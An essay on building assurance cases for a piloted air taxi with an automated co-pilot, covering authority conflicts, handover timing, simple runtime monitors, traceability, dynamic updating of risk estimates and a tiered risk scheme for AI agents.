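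The strongest doubt is that the table may omit a function or a mode. An earlier version left out switching a sensor back on. Alves and colleagues want a case to be "indefeasible", which means the team has searched so thoroughly that it can't imagine new information that would change the conclusion. Where unknown dangers may remain, they would accept a separate claim acknowledging them, although no one could supply evidence for it. They would prefer to improve the system or the case until that claim was unnecessary. I think stating the gap openly is useful because it shows reviewers where the case is weakest.

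### Where authority overlaps, a rule settles any conflict

The pilot and co-pilot are both allowed to fly the approach and to break off the landing. The designers could decide that the pilot's steering always overrides the co-pilot's. They could also decide that once either crew member breaks off a landing, the aircraft climbs to a set height and neither can cancel the climb before then.

An analysis of unsafe combinations would show whether the designers had found every overlap. The team could follow SAE International's recommended practice on the human side of STPA, *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Recommended Practices for Evaluations of Safety-Critical Systems* (2023). Proofs over contracts could then show that the co-pilot's software complies with the rules, and simulator trials could test whether pilots remember the rules when the co-pilot does something unexpected.

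The main doubt is whether the right agent prevails when the pilot and the automation conflict. Alves and colleagues describe a pilot who has a seizure and kicks the rudder pedal as far as it will go. The automation would have to detect that the pilot is incapacitated, take over the controls, and confirm that the pilot is competent before giving them back. It can't do this if the pilot's steering always takes priority. But an automation that is allowed to overrule the pilot might also lock out a healthy pilot who is making a sharp correction because the automation has failed.

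They conclude from a similar case, a malicious crew, that a design cannot both protect the aircraft from its pilots and let them override faulty automation. They argue that any situation can have only one ultimate authority and that designers must choose it beforehand, because otherwise whoever decides what the situation is becomes the ultimate authority.

The logic is sound for cases that the automation can't tell apart. But a design could deal with many cases of both kinds, for example by taking over only when the pilot makes an extreme movement and doesn't answer a spoken challenge. It would still make some mistakes, so the assurance case has to state which mistake the designers preferred to risk and how often they expect it.

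### Transfers of authority finish in the time available

Suppose the co-pilot detects that it can't continue an approach, and the pilot has 12 seconds to take over before the aircraft leaves its safe path. In trials, pilots take 7 seconds on average, but one in ten takes more than 12. The average alone would make the handover look safe, so the evidence should be the distribution of times from realistic trials with qualified pilots.

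A transfer can also be too quick, so an argument that covers only speed would miss a hazard. Alves and colleagues imagine a pilot who leaves the flight deck and misses an instruction from air traffic control to change altitude during the approach. The pilot returns, finds the aircraft climbing, and asks for control to go back to the old altitude. The automation should keep control until it has briefed the pilot and they have agreed on what to do next.

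The designers could make the claim easier to support by having the automated co-pilot keep flying until the pilot confirms the takeover. But the co-pilot may not be able to keep flying. Automation often hands over because it has lost something it needs, as on flight 447, so this safeguard may be missing when a slow pilot needs it. The assurance case would need separate evidence of what the co-pilot can still do after each kind of failure.

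### The responsible agent can intervene

The pilot is responsible for the landing site but can't choose it until the last minute. To intervene before then, the pilot needs to know which pad the ground operator has assigned and have time to break off the landing if the pad is unsuitable. Evidence that the pilot can do this could come from a human error analysis, a simulation of the monitoring workload, and trials in which the ground operator assigns an unsuitable pad.

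Neogi and colleagues point out that even a pilot with enough time and skill may have lost track of the situation. They also describe a fault in the rotor control system of an eight-rotor aircraft for which it is unclear what, if anything, a pilot could do. For such a fault, the designers would have to remove the pilot from the argument and rely on something else, such as a backup controller.

Simulations of monitoring suggest that a responsible agent won't detect every problem. The industry also has little experience of analysing the pilot as part of the system. According to Alves and colleagues, it had never carried out a fault tree analysis of the pilot and the aircraft's electronics together. This type of analysis traces an accident back through the combinations of events that could cause it.

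The strongest doubt is that the evidence will go out of date. If the co-pilot flies nearly every approach, a pilot who recovered well in the first year's trials may do worse in the third. The company could require regular manual landings, but it would then have to show they are enough to maintain the skill.

### Changes stay within what the team analysed

Some changes are part of the design, such as passing authority to the pilot in the last minute. Others come from outside, such as updated procedures, which Alves and colleagues warn may reach the automation and the pilot at different times. Suppose nobody may switch off a sensor in the last 60 seconds before touchdown, and the company shortens this period to 45 seconds. It updates the automated co-pilot on Monday but briefs the pilots on Friday. Until the briefing, the co-pilot may request the pilot's agreement to switch off a sensor between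 60 and 45 seconds before touchdown, when the pilot thinks this is forbidden.

Evidence for this claim could include settings that nobody can change in flight and a check before take-off that everyone has the same procedures. Alves and colleagues also recommend a separate program that monitors the whole flight against a model of safe flight. The model can be much simpler than the software that flies the aircraft. For instance, it might contain a rule that the landing gear should be up above 5,000 feet except in an emergency, without the logic for deciding when to raise it.

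Engineers can't simply multiply the failure rates of the main system and the monitor, because the same unusual situation might defeat both. But a simple monitor may have a good chance of containing no relevant faults at all. In that case:

probability that both fail ≤ (probability that the main system fails) × (probability that the monitor contains a fault)

If the main system fails on one occasion in 1,000 and the monitor has a 1 per cent chance of containing a fault, the probability that both fail on a given occasion is at most 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. This bound applies only to the property being monitored. A monitor that checks who is flying won't detect that the pilot has an old set of procedures, so the strongest doubt is again about changes nobody thought to check.

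### Tracing a design decision to a hazard

All five claims depend on small design decisions, such as the five seconds allowed for agreement about a sensor. Years later, an engineer might change that number without knowing why someone chose it. Traceability means keeping links between each hazard, the requirements that address it, the design decisions that satisfy them and the evidence for each.

Nancy Leveson's Intent Specification format organises a system's documents in this way. Each technical level gives the reasons for the one below it, and links connect related entries. The table applies the format's seven levels to the air taxi's sensor rule.

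| Level | Entry for the air taxi |
| --- | --- |
| Programme management | The safety team reviews the hazard list after every design change |
| System purpose | Hazard: the aircraft descends towards the pad with its position unknown |
| Design principles | The pilot and co-pilot must agree, because each may have information that the other lacks |
| System behaviour | If they don't select the same sensor within five seconds, the aircraft breaks off the landing |
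| Design representation | A software module compares the two selections |
| Physical representation | The module's code, and the switch that disconnects a sensor |
| Operations | The company trains pilots in the rule and records every disagreement |

If pilots ask for eight seconds instead of five, an engineer can follow the links upwards to find that the limit protects against descending with an unknown position. The engineer can then follow the links downwards and to the evidence to find which code, proofs and trials the change affects. In an assurance case, the hazard and the reason for the rule would support the argument, and the proofs and trials would be the evidence.

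*Beyond Human Error*, from CRUSER, a robotics programme at the US Naval Postgraduate School, claims that no current method links the desired properties of a whole system to requirements that engineers can formally verify, particularly for human-machine teams. This seems too strong, since the AHMIIAS project proved nine properties of a pilot and co-pilot team from contracts for its members. But people had to choose those properties. A link between a property and a hazard can record why they thought the property would prevent the hazard, but reviewers still have to judge whether they were right.

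### Updating the case while the aircraft is in service

Engineers traditionally finish an assurance case before a system enters service and expect to change it rarely. They take any change forced by experience as a sign that the original argument was wrong. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) proposes linking the case to data from operations so that the operator can keep checking whether the case's assumptions hold.

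They use a *measure* for something the system records directly, a *metric* for a value calculated from measures, and an *indicator* for a target that the metric should meet over a given period. Each indicator belongs to a particular part of the case, such as a claim or an assumption. For the air taxi's third claim, the measure could be how long each takeover lasts, the metric could be the number of late takeovers, and the indicator could be no more than one late takeover in 500 flights.

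Denney and colleagues also give a rule for updating the probability of an unwanted event. If the event happened *m* times in *N* earlier flights or simulations, its estimated probability is *p* = *m*/*N*, and the expected number in the next *k* flights is *k* × *p*. If the number observed in those flights is no higher than *k* × *p*, rounded to the nearest whole number, the estimate stays the same. Otherwise the operator adds the new results to the old ones and recalculates *p*.

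Suppose there were 2 late takeovers in 1,000 simulated flights, so *p* = 0.002 and the expected number in the next 500 flights is 1. If there are 4, the new estimate is (2 + 4)/(1,000 + 500) = 0.004, twice the old one. The operator then recalculates the risk of an accident. If the risk is still below the approved limit, the operator can improve the safeguards or accept the increase. If it's above the limit, the aircraft should stop flying.

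The rule has two weaknesses. It would raise the estimate in about 26 per cent of these checks even if nothing had changed, because two or more late takeovers would occur by chance that often when 1 is expected. The threshold also rises with the estimate. After the update, the operator would expect 2 late takeovers in the next 500 flights, so gradually worsening performance could come to look normal. The approved limit on accident risk therefore has to stay fixed.

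Updates can also happen during a flight. Denney and colleagues' main example is an aircraft that taxis by itself, using a camera and a neural network to estimate its distance from the centreline. They trained the network in clear and overcast weather, so shadows or a runway intersection without a centreline may cause errors in its estimates. As the aircraft moves, their software forecasts the chance that it will stray too far sideways and can trigger a precaution.

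A display can colour each claim green, orange or red according to the current evidence. Denney and colleagues offer a strict rule, where one red claim turns the conclusion red, and a more permissive one, where a green claim beside the red one can keep the conclusion from turning red. The air taxi's argument needs the strict rule because all five claims have to be true. For example, a clear rule for settling conflicts doesn't make up for transfers that take too long.

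Neogi and colleagues suggest introducing new kinds of team in stages, which would provide the first data. They would begin with work such as hurricane relief or fighting wildfires, where the people exposed to the unknown risk could also benefit substantially. This order is sensible, although results from firefighting wouldn't show how a pilot copes with a crowded city landing site.

### Levels as a trigger for evidence

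Levels of automation are still useful early in this process, when a regulator has to decide how much evidence to request, often before the designers have settled who may veto what. A level is quick to assign and helps the regulator treat similar applications alike. EASA appears to use its AI levels this way.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) classifies the risk of AI agents in organisations. It rates levels 1 and 2 of Feng and colleagues' five levels of autonomy as low risk, levels 3 and 4 as medium and level 5 as high. Assessors also score the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as the harm it could cause, whether people can undo its actions, and how many other systems it can reach.

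| Risk tier | When it applies | Examples of controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Every dimension scores 1 | Documentation, audit logs, basic human oversight |
| Medium | The highest score is 2; autonomy levels 3 and 4 can also raise a borderline case | Limits on behaviour, an off-switch, closer monitoring |
| High | Any dimension scores 3, or the autonomy level is 5 | Validation by a third party |

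Liu and colleagues also use the average score to separate low from medium risk, but under their rules the average never changes the tier. If every score is 1, the average is 1, and a single score of 2 is enough for the medium tier.

The scheme's best feature is that low autonomy can't cancel out another danger. An agent that needs approval for every payment would still be in the high tier if it had full authority to carry out transactions. A group of agents takes the highest tier of any member. Users should reassess the system when its abilities, tools or setting change.

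Levels can also show that a different kind of expertise is needed. Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, in *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, write that the Royal Navy has separate organisations to show that equipment is safe to operate and that people operate it safely. At high degrees of autonomy these two questions begin to merge, and the navy would also need specialists to assess AI models and their training data.

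But Spayne and colleagues, who interviewed 20 people from the Ministry of Defence and industry, also conclude that autonomy is an adjustable state rather than a fixed capability. A ship might sail itself on a quiet crossing and have a full crew in battle. A regulator who uses levels as a trigger should therefore base it on the highest level the system can reach in service, including after a software update.

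The safety claim itself shouldn't rest on the level, because developers may be tempted to describe a system as merely advisory to avoid extra work, and because any of the air taxi's five claims could be false at any level. Even a co-pilot that needs the pilot's consent for every action could hand over the approach to a pilot who needs 14 seconds when only 12 remain.
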